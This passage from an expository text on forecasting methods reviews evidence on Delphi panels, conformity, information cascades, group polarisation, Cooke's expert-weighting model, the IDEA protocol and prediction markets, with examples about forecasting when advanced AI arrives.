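By 1969 organisations had completed, started or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies, by Dalkey's rough estimate. Hardly anyone had checked whether the method made answers more accurate. Most of the forecasts were about events years away, so Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method on questions whose answers were already known. They asked students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a sensible estimate. Dalkey reports ten experiments in one place and eleven in another.

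The first experiment compared Delphi directly with discussion. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten of the twenty questions by Delphi questionnaire and the other ten by discussion. The students answered the questionnaires in separate cubicles over four rounds. The discussions were far more orderly than most committee meetings. A randomly chosen leader helped the group list what it knew, work out the answer in several ways and compare the results.

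The questionnaire group was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group on 7. The questionnaires did no worse than a careful discussion in this experiment. But if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four, so the result by itself is only weak evidence that questionnaires are more accurate.

In the second experiment, 23 people first gave separate estimates. They then saw the median and quartiles and estimated again. Finally they talked in groups of two or three and gave a third estimate. Dalkey compared the whole group's median after each stage.

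| Group median for 20 questions | After feedback | After discussion, compared with feedback | After both, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Same | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Less accurate | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Feedback improved twice as many medians as it made worse. Discussion changed more medians, but made almost as many worse as better. However, the discussion always came last, and no comparison group answered a third time without it. In the first experiment, the questionnaire answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. Part of the apparent effect of discussion may therefore have come from asking people the same question too many times.

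Dalkey also reports a study by Robert Campbell that used real forecasts. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of sixteen economic indices. Some groups used Delphi, and the others could talk freely and use any method. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on 2, a much more lopsided result than 13 to 7. But indices for one economy over one period tend to rise and fall together, so the sixteen results are weaker evidence than sixteen independent tests would be. If the Delphi groups happened to judge the general state of the economy better, they would have been more accurate on many of the indices at once.

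Campbell then brought the groups together to discuss four or five of the indices. In the two groups that had used Delphi, discussion made the forecasts worse in three of four cases for one group and four of five for the other. In the two groups that had already been free to talk, it improved them in three of four cases and three of five. One possible explanation is that people who have already seen the range of opinion have less to gain from a meeting, but there are too few cases to be sure.

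Across the series, feedback between the first two rounds made the group's median more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and left it unchanged on 80. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the improvements were small.

Exchanging reasons, which should be the most valuable part of a Delphi, did not improve accuracy when Dalkey tested it. He had one group explain its extreme answers and read a summary of the explanations, while another group saw only the statistics. This result may not apply to forecasts about AI. People can say little to defend a guess about telephones in Africa, but a forecaster who expects slow progress in AI can point to a shortage of chips or a flaw in a benchmark that others have overlooked.

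### Agreement without accuracy

Delphi reliably brings answers closer together. For the repeated questions in the 1964 study, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of its original size. The gap would shrink even if people moved towards the median only because they had seen it, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the group's answers became more accurate.

Suppose five people expect an event in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2090. The median is 2045 and the middle half runs from 2035 to 2060. After seeing these figures, each person moves their date halfway towards the median. The new dates are roughly 2037, 2040, 2045, 2052 and 2067. The middle half now runs from 2040 to 2052, half its former width, but the median has not moved. If the event happens in 2055, the median is ten years early in both rounds, and only the first round's middle half includes the right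 year.

In general, if each estimate x moves a fraction λ of the way towards the median M, the new estimate is

x′ = x + λ(M − x),

and its distance from the median is (1 − λ) times the old distance. Every measure of spread shrinks by the same factor, while the error of the median stays exactly as it was. People at the extremes may well improve, because they move towards the group, so the average individual can gain even when the group gains nothing. Dalkey found something like this among the students. Individual scores improved a great deal between rounds, while the group's answer improved only a little.

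He also found that in the first round, the questions with the widest spread of answers had the largest average errors. After feedback, the error for any given spread was larger than in the first round. Someone who treats agreement in a later round as if people had reached it independently will therefore trust it too much.

Convergence alone cannot move the median, so the improvement in the students' medians needs another explanation. Dalkey called the people who kept their first answer holdouts and those who changed it swingers. The holdouts' first answers were usually more accurate. Suppose the true answer is 100, the holdouts average 110 and an equal number of swingers average 150. The group's average is 130, and the swingers move halfway towards it, to 140. Because the holdouts do not move, the group's average falls to 125, which is closer to the true answer.

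This mechanism depends on the holdouts being better informed than the swingers. If the holdouts instead averaged 150 and the swingers 110, the same movement would raise the group's average from 130 to 135. Students who refused to change an estimate about telephones often had good grounds for it. People who refuse to change a forecast about human-level AI may know more than others, or they may simply have defended the same date for years, and nobody can yet tell which.

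(Dalkey's explanation is incomplete, as he recognised. People whose answers were further from the truth also tended to change more, even among those who were equally far from the median. Seeing the feedback seems to have prompted some of them to use knowledge that they had neglected the first time.)

Some of the convergence in 1964 may have had nothing to do with feedback. Only 15% of the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one, so different groups of people produced the first and last medians. World events may also have affected the estimates. Between June 1963 and January 1964, none of the war panel's returning members raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed the new optimism to events in those seven months.

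### Sackman's attack and the replies

The harshest criticism came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and social experiments and concluded that it was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". He allowed that it might have some value as an informal way to generate ideas, but he wanted researchers to use rigorous questionnaires and experiments for anything more.

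Harold Sackman developed the case against Delphi in a book, *Delphi Critique* (1975). He doubted that the experts on these panels forecast better than informed outsiders or had been chosen by a defensible rule. He thought that feedback created artificial agreement by showing panelists where the majority stood. He also objected to anonymity, Delphi's main selling point, arguing that anonymous panelists had little reason to think hard and never had to answer for careless guesses.

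Gordon and Helmer had already conceded some of this in their own critique of the 1964 study, where they listed its ambiguous questions, its changing panels and the uneven knowledge of its respondents. They also said they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons and let the others criticise those reasons, even if it took another round. But they regarded these as faults of one early experiment. They pointed out that committees also suffer from vague questions and doubtful experts, and are subject to oratory and the authority of prominent members as well.

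Peter Goldschmidt defended Delphi in 1975, arguing that Sackman had shown that many Delphi studies were poor but had not shown that the method itself was. Joseph Coates replied to Sackman that Delphi is valuable less for producing a reliable consensus than for making participants think about a complicated problem and question their assumptions. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) proposed another standard, judging forecasts by whether they help planners separate avoidable from unavoidable uncertainty.

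Goldschmidt's point is fair, though it puts the burden on defenders to produce better studies. Coates's reply concedes more than it seems to, because if the purpose of a Delphi is to make its members think, the organisers should publish the arguments and be very cautious about publishing a median date. Readers who were not on the panel see only the date. Sackman identified a real drawback of anonymity, but organisers can reduce it by hiding names from the other panel members while keeping a private record, then scoring everyone's forecasts later. The RAND studies did not do this, and it would have been of little use for questions about 2000 or 2050.

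Later evidence was more favorable to Delphi than Sackman's assessment. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the existing experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi did better than a simple combination of separate first estimates in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and worse in one, with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, some of which allow people to talk under set rules.

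Most of those experiments were closer to Dalkey's than to Gordon and Helmer's. They often used students instead of experts, asked about facts or events in the near future, and fed back little more than a median or an average. Rowe and Wright suspected that a Delphi with experts and a fuller exchange of reasons might perform better. They wanted researchers to find out why people change their estimates between rounds, since the figures can be the same whether a panel responds to a good argument or to the median.

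## How discussion misleads groups, and expert elicitation as a remedy

People in a group may change their minds because they heard a good argument or because they noticed they were outnumbered. Psychologists began to separate these causes in the early 1950s, while RAND was designing the Delphi method. Economists later showed that a group can reach a wrong conclusion even when every member reasons correctly.

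### Conformity

Solomon Asch first reported the best-known experiments on group pressure in 1951. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes how a male college student joined a group of about eight for what looked like a test of eyesight. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were all working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line at least three-quarters of an inch too long or too short. The student answered next to last, after hearing nearly all the others.

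The 123 students were wrong on 36.8% of those comparisons, while people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave a wrong answer, and slightly more than a quarter gave one at least eight times out of twelve.

Asch also varied the size of the majority, as he described in *Opinion and social pressure*. One opponent had almost no effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6%, and three raised it to 31.8%. Adding more than three made little difference. A single ally who gave the right answer cut the errors by three-quarters.

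The result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (*The power of social influence*, 2023) repeated the experiment with five accomplices in each group and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers lowered it only to 25%. When the questions were about politics instead of lines, people went along with the group 38% of the time.

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) distinguishes two reasons people give in to a majority. Some take the majority's answer as information, and several of the students Asch tested said afterwards that their eyes must have been wrong. Others know they are right but do not want to look foolish. People make far fewer errors when they answer privately, so the fear of looking foolish probably explains many of the errors. Delphi's anonymity should help with this fear, but a panellist who reads the group's median can still take it as information.

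Deferring to others is often sensible. Someone who knows little about computer chips should probably move towards the view of five people who may know more. But this goes wrong if the five were also deferring to somebody else.

### Cascades

In an information cascade, people speak in turn, and later speakers have good reason to ignore their own evidence and follow the earlier ones. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it in the laboratory in 1997.

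A version of their experiment uses two urns. Urn A contains two red balls and one blue, and urn B contains two blue and one red. The experimenter secretly picks an urn by tossing a coin. Each person draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn it is. The colour of a ball therefore points to the correct urn two times in three. A cascade can start as follows:

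1. The first person draws red and says "A". Everyone else can infer that the ball was red.
2. The second person also draws red and says "A". (If the ball had been blue, the two draws would have cancelled out. We assume that people in this position go with their own ball.)
3. The third person draws blue. Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of A and each blue ball halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of A. The third person says "A" despite the blue ball.
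4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third guess, because the third person would have said "A" whatever the colour. The fourth person therefore faces the same odds and says "A" too, and so does everyone after that.

The group may well be wrong even though nobody has made a mistake. The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the process starts again with the next two. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore right with probability (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9), or 80%, however many people join it. If 101 people wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

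Cascades also form quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is (4/9)⁵, or about 2%. If the first two of a hundred people announce the wrong urn, about 65 of the other 98 will draw a ball that favors the correct urn, but all 98 will announce the wrong one. In Anderson and Holt's laboratory experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were uneven enough to start one.

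A cascade is easier to break than its size suggests, because it rests on only two balls. Someone allowed three draws who got three blue balls should say "B" even after a hundred people had said "A". People could also avoid cascades by announcing the colour of the ball instead of their guess. Similarly, forecasters could publish the evidence behind their dates and say what dates they would have given without other people's forecasts.

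### Information that nobody mentions

People often leave out the evidence that matters, even when they are free to describe it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. The other facts about all three were neutral.

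In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, so A looked poor to each of them. The four members together still had all eight good points and could have pooled them by telling each other what they knew. The instructions warned them that they might have different information.

| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
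|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Parts that made most members favour B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Parts that split members between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion slightly lowered support for A in the groups with divided information, where it should have raised it most. Stasser and Titus had expected members who disagreed about B and C to search more thoroughly and discover A's merits, but this did not happen. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information included at least two people who favoured A from the start.

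Stasser and Titus explain this partly by the number of people who can mention a fact. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer. After the discussion, members with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the beginning.

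A panel on AI has the same problem if its members spend their time discussing a benchmark chart they have all seen. The organiser can reduce this by asking each member in advance what they know that the others probably don't.

It also helps if people believe the question has an answer they can find. In a later experiment by Stasser and Stewart, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed who did it. When members had different clues, groups that thought they had enough evidence to solve the case found the murderer about twice as often as groups that thought they could only make a judgement. Forecasters discussing 2050 know that nobody in the group can establish the answer.

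### Polarisation

If people mostly mention facts that support their existing view, discussion should make that view more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. Sunstein describes an early example that James Stoner found in 1961. Graduate students of management considered twelve dilemmas, such as whether a man with a secure job for life should join a new company. For each, they gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. They then discussed the dilemmas in groups and had to agree on an answer.

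Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted worse odds than their members had typically accepted alone. When the students later answered in private, 39% of their answers had moved towards risk and 16% towards caution.

Psychologists first took this to mean that groups like risk. But other dilemmas, such as whether to get married, made groups more cautious. The shift depends on where the members start, and groups that start near one end of the scale usually move furthest. Sunstein gives a social explanation in addition to the one-sided supply of arguments. People want to compare well with the rest of the group, so when they learn that others lean further in the direction they admire, they move that way too.

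Polarisation can be justified. Suppose three people start from even odds about an event, and each then finds independent evidence that raises its probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If they pool their evidence, the odds become (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. All three should leave the discussion more confident than any of them was before it. But if their evidence all came from the same paper, they should stay at 70%. An outsider who sees only that the group moved from 70% to 93% can't tell whether its members combined three pieces of evidence or counted one piece three times.

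Sunstein notes that groups do not systematically polarise in the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls". The organisers give a varied group of citizens material on each side of the issue, so the arguments do not depend on which way the members already lean. Organisers of a panel on AI could do the same, though they would need to find people who disagree with each other to write the material.

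### When contact between forecasters helps

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see others' estimates but not the reasons behind them. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, students saw nothing between rounds, the group's average, or everyone's answers.

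The students who saw other answers became more confident and their answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The answers often converged on a wrong value, so their range was less likely to include the true one.

The result is evidence against Delphi's feedback, but it has limits. Simon Farrell pointed out the same year that the typical individual had improved more than the group, as in Dalkey's experiments. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes the finding as surprising, because earlier experiments had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Lorenz's team used only six questions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

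Whose answers people see may matter more than whether they see any. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Each person made an estimate alone, then revised it twice. In one kind of group, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In another, everyone saw the answer of the same central person. People in a control group didn't see anyone else's answers.

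When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate. As Dalkey had found at RAND, people with better first estimates tended to change them less, so the average moved towards their estimates. When everyone saw the same person's answer, the average moved towards that answer, and became more accurate only if the answer happened to be in the direction of the truth. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) concludes that the key feature of a network for this kind of task is centralisation, the degree to which a few people have most of the influence.

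In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are spread. Suppose the true value is 100 and six people guess 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 1,000. Their mean is 250, but if they all copied one member chosen at random, they would be within 20 of the truth five times in six. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often include a few very late dates, but an organiser can limit their influence by using the median, without giving one person control of the group.

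The most encouraging result comes from groups that exchanged reasons. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

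Twenty people could be more accurate than thousands because the crowd's first answers shared an error that discussion seems to have reduced. Someone who guesses 1,000 metres for the tower might reconsider when another person works out the height from the number of storeys in a similar building. Because the groups talked separately, one group's bad argument could not spread to the others, so averaging still removed many of the errors specific to one group.

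Taken together, the experiments suggest that contact is most likely to help under these conditions:

- People write down their own estimate before they learn anyone else's.
- No one person has much more influence than the others.
- Those who know more change their estimates less.
- Members have different information, and can recognise a good argument when they hear it.
- Several groups talk separately, and the organiser combines their answers.

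None of these guarantees success. Lorenz's students also wrote down their first estimates alone, but the group became no more accurate. The questions in these experiments also had known answers, such as the height of a tower, and people may recognise a good argument about such questions more easily than one about the year 2050.

### Cooke's classical model

Formal expert elicitation sets rules for choosing experts, asking them for numbers and combining their answers. Engineers and regulators developed it for risks such as nuclear accidents, where they had too little data to estimate the probabilities directly.

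One problem is deciding which experts to trust. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked scientists how well they and their colleagues would do on a set of questions. The scientists largely agreed on who the best experts were, but their rankings were a poor guide to who answered accurately.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed measuring accuracy instead. In his "classical model", set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert first answers test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that, in their view, the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

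The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. Let pᵢ be the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share over N questions. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. It is close to 1 for an excellent fit and close to 0 for a very poor one.

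An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to interval i and rᵢ is the share of the whole range of plausible values that the interval covers. The organiser averages this score over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores.

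Suppose Dana and Erik each answer 20 test questions about quantities between 0 and 100. Both always give 50 as their middle estimate, but Dana's 90% range is 20 to 80, while Erik's is 40 to 60.

| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four intervals (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.007 |
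| Weight | 97% | 3% |

Erik's 90% ranges contained the truth only 12 times out of 20. His gap is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3), or 0.311, and multiplying by 40 gives 12.4. A well-calibrated expert would reach that figure only about six times in a thousand. Erik is five times as informative as Dana, but his calibration score is 160 times lower, so he gets less weight. Calibration nearly always outweighs informativeness. Cooke also sets a minimum calibration score, and experts who score below it get no weight.

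The organiser then asks the questions that matter and takes a weighted average of the experts' answers. If Dana gives a volcano a 30% chance of erupting within ten years and Erik gives it 80%, the combined forecast is about 32%, compared with 55% under equal weights. As with the Brier score, the experts have no reason to exaggerate, because in the long run they can expect the most weight if they state what they believe.

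### The IDEA protocol

Cooke's model does not require the experts to talk to each other. The IDEA protocol, which Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, has them discuss the questions but give their final answers separately. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They also write down their reasons.
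2. **Discuss.** Everyone sees the answers without names. A facilitator asks the group to explain differences, compare evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, without trying to reach agreement.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers, usually by giving them equal weight.

The protocol addresses most of the faults that the experiments exposed. Experts cannot start a cascade with their first estimates, because each gives one before seeing anyone else's. Written reasons make it harder for a fact to go unmentioned, and private final answers reduce the pressure to conform. The facilitator has some of the power that Delphi's organisers had, but the experts take part in the discussion and can correct a bad summary of their views.

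Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which forecast 14 physical and biological events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Because participants forecast real events, the results are better evidence about forecasting than answers to questions about the Eiffel Tower. But every group used the protocol, so some of the gain in the second round may have come from having more time to think.

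### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's supporters could point to dozens of studies in which his weights did better than equal weights, but these studies often used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. This favored his weights, because a formula that picks the people who did best on a set of questions will look good on those questions.

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen tried a fairer comparison. He removed one test question at a time, set the experts' weights using the remaining questions, and checked the combined forecast on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in 9 or more studies by chance about one time in five.

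Cooke objected that this check is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the combined forecast is then tested on that same question. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights from 80% of the questions in each study, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged over all possible splits. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of 33 studies, a result that would occur by luck about one time in a thousand. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, they scored higher in 32 of 33.

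This is good evidence that the weights capture some real skill. But the performance-weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, which made them about twice as informative. They were less well calibrated than the equally weighted forecasts on new questions, so someone who mainly needs to avoid bad surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Luck also affects the weights more than their precise formula suggests. Under Cooke's definition of the calibration score, a perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to get 0.1 as 0.9. If two such experts are equally informative, there is about a one-in-three chance that one gets more than three times the weight of the other. More test questions don't change this, although they do help identify badly calibrated experts. If nearly all the weight goes to one or two people, the group loses much of the benefit of averaging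 independent errors.

### Choosing test questions for advanced AI

Cooke's method assumes that the test questions require the same skill as the questions that matter. This is plausible for volcanoes, which have erupted many times, so an organiser can expect an expert's answers about past eruptions to reveal something about their judgement of the next one. The assumption is harder to justify for human-level AI, because it has never arrived before and researchers disagree about what would make it arrive sooner or later.

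An organiser could test experts on next year's benchmark scores, which would favour people who follow AI models closely. Questions about how quickly factories adopted electric motors would favour economic historians, and questions about the output of chip factories would favour people who know the industry. Each of these subjects could be relevant to forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, but nobody knows how relevant.

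The choice of test questions could determine the combined forecast. Suppose Dana gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 and Erik gives 80%. If the test questions are about the history of technology and the two experts score as they did in the table, the combined forecast is 32%. If the questions are about benchmarks and their scores are reversed, it is 78%. Both forecasts would come with impressive calibration scores, but the scores would not show which expert understands AGI better.

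Researchers can check whether people who forecast next year's benchmarks accurately also hold different views about 2050, but they can't yet check whether those views are more accurate. An organiser can avoid choosing whose forecasts to weight more heavily by using the IDEA protocol with equal weights, but this assumes that we can't tell from anything we observe about the experts whose forecast of AGI deserves more trust.

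## Prediction markets, from 1988

In a prediction market, forecasters set their own weights by choosing how much money to stake, whereas in Cooke's method the organiser decides how much weight each expert gets. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 55 cents, someone who gives the event a 70% chance expects to gain 15 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, while someone who gives it a 40% chance has a reason to sell. Their trades move the price until nobody wants to trade, and observers read the resulting price as the probability of the event.

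### The Iowa market

In 1988 four professors at the University of Iowa were talking in a bar about Jesse Jackson's strong result in a Democratic presidential primary, which the polls had not predicted. According to The Gazette, a local newspaper, they wondered why a market could not combine information about an election the way the stock market does for a company.

They opened one that June. The university's lawyers worried about gambling and securities laws, so only people at the university could trade. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) reports that 192 people put in $4,967, about $26 each. For $2.50, a trader got one share in each candidate. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times that candidate's fraction of the vote, rather than all or nothing. A price of $1.33 for George Bush therefore implied a vote share of 53.2%.

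On the eve of the election, market prices implied that Bush would win 53.2% of the vote and Michael Dukakis 45.2%. They received 53.2% and 45.4%. The final polls from six organisations, excluding undecided voters, gave Bush a lead of 4 to 12 points. The market implied a lead of 8.1 points, close to the actual 7.9.

The traders were more Republican than the country, 71% were men, and they tended to interpret events such as the debates in favour of their own candidate. Forsythe and colleagues credit the market's accuracy to a minority of "marginal traders", who showed little of this bias and kept trading close to the prevailing price. If this is right, a market can be accurate even when many of its traders judge poorly, as long as some good judges are willing to trade against them.

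The market's success in one election could have been luck, but Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, cite a comparison with 964 polls from five presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. They add that this advantage disappeared when other researchers averaged the polls and reduced early leads, which tend to fade. Much of the market's success may therefore have come from averaging, which doesn't require betting.

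### Betting on scientific disputes

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use betting for questions that take much longer to settle. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward researchers for being popular instead of right, and proposed a market in "idea futures" where researchers could bet money on their claims.

One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published a theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still rejected it. Wegener could have offered to bet on the theory at odds of 1 to 4, implying a 20% chance that it was right, with a panel of geologists to judge a century later. Opponents would have had to bet against the theory or leave the 20% estimate unchallenged. When opinion turned in the 1960s, Wegener's children could have sold the bets at a profit without waiting for the panel.

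Hanson also imagined a laboratory that spends $300,000 to measure the mass of a neutrino. It keeps the result secret while it buys bets at the old price, then publishes it and makes $400,000 when the price moves. The market would then pay for research as well as collect opinions.

In 2015 a team that included the economist Anna Dreber tested prediction markets on whether psychology experiments would give the same result when repeated. *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, traces the idea to Hanson's paper. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the result would repeat, the markets were right about 71% of 41 studies, compared with 58% for a survey of participants beforehand. The difference is about five studies, which is encouraging but not strong evidence.

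The Simply Statistics blog post *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that only an experiment can give real information about a hypothesis, and that few bettors will have done one. This goes too far for psychology, where an experienced reader can often spot a doubtful result. The objection is stronger against a market on AI in 2050, since nobody can run the relevant experiment yet.

The best-known setback for prediction markets came in 2003, when the US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market before trading had begun. The market, which Hanson had helped to design and the department's research agency, DARPA, was funding, would have let people bet on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism on 28 July, and the cancellation came the next day. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*,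 quotes DARPA's defence that futures markets are "often better than expert opinions".

The senators feared that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks. The planned stakes were too small for profit to be a serious motive, but the worry is reasonable for larger markets, because anyone who can cause an event can bet on it first.

### When a price is a probability

Charles Manski noticed that researchers had been reading prices as probabilities without showing why they should. Suppose that traders have equal budgets, and each stakes everything on whichever side looks too cheap. If a fraction s of them buy "yes" at price π, they get s/π contracts per dollar of average budget. The others get (1 − s)/(1 − π) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so

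s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π), which gives s = π.

On Manski's assumptions, the price equals the fraction of traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price. In October 2002, a contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power by the following June cost 75 cents, so three-quarters of traders would have put the chance above 75%. Their average belief could have been as low as 56%, if those traders were just above 75% and the rest thought it impossible, or as high as 94%, if those traders were certain and the rest were just below 75%.

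Few people stake everything they have on one bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders, for whom an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. Under one standard version of this assumption (logarithmic utility), a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

y(q − π)/(π(1 − π))

contracts, and sells if the number is negative. Purchases and sales have to cancel out, which happens only when π is the average belief weighted by wealth.

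Suppose Dana and Erik, with their 30% and 80% forecasts of AGI by 2040, trade in such a market. If they are equally rich, the price is 55 cents. If Erik has nine times as much money, it is 75 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that accurate traders should grow richer over time, so the weights may come to reflect skill. But that takes many resolved questions, and Erik may have made his money by forecasting elections, which may not show skill at forecasting AGI. Cooke's method has the same difficulty when an organiser has to choose test questions for AGI.

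Other assumptions about caution usually gave prices close to the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and about 62% of the public thought he would win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the average belief that would fit both facts under several assumptions, and it was always near 55%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied more simply that a price can predict well even if it isn't the traders' average belief. This seems right. Calibration tests how well prices predict, and it was good overall in the 2026 check of about a million resolved questions.

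Reading a price as the traders' average belief is much less safe for very small probabilities. At a price of 2 cents, Manski's limits allow an average belief anywhere from 0.04% to almost 4%, a hundredfold range. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that prices differed most from beliefs near 0 and 1.

It fails too when the event changes what money is worth. In Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, a formula for the price at which someone will neither buy nor sell takes this into account. With two outcomes, it is

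π = pv/(pv + (1 − p)w),

where p is the person's probability for the event, v is the value to them of an extra dollar if it happens, and w is the value if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance but expects it to make everyone so rich that a dollar matters half as much. They will pay only 33 cents for the contract.

### Hanson's market maker

Markets also need enough people who want to trade. Yiling Chen and David Pennock explain that a market with few traders tends to stay that way, because people don't want to wait for a partner and posting an offer gives away information. Traders also have a reason to refuse any bet they are offered, since the other person may know something they don't.

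Hanson's solution was a computer program that always offers to trade, with a sponsor who accepts a limited loss. If traders hold qᵢ contracts on outcome i, they have paid in total

C = b·ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

measured from whatever C was at the start. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b)/Σ exp(qⱼ/b). The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet on a yes-or-no question. Both prices are 50 cents, and C is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. Someone now buys 50 "yes" contracts:

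1. The new value of C is 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or $97.41.
2. The buyer pays the difference, about $28.10, or 56 cents per contract.
3. The price of "yes" rises to e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or 62 cents.

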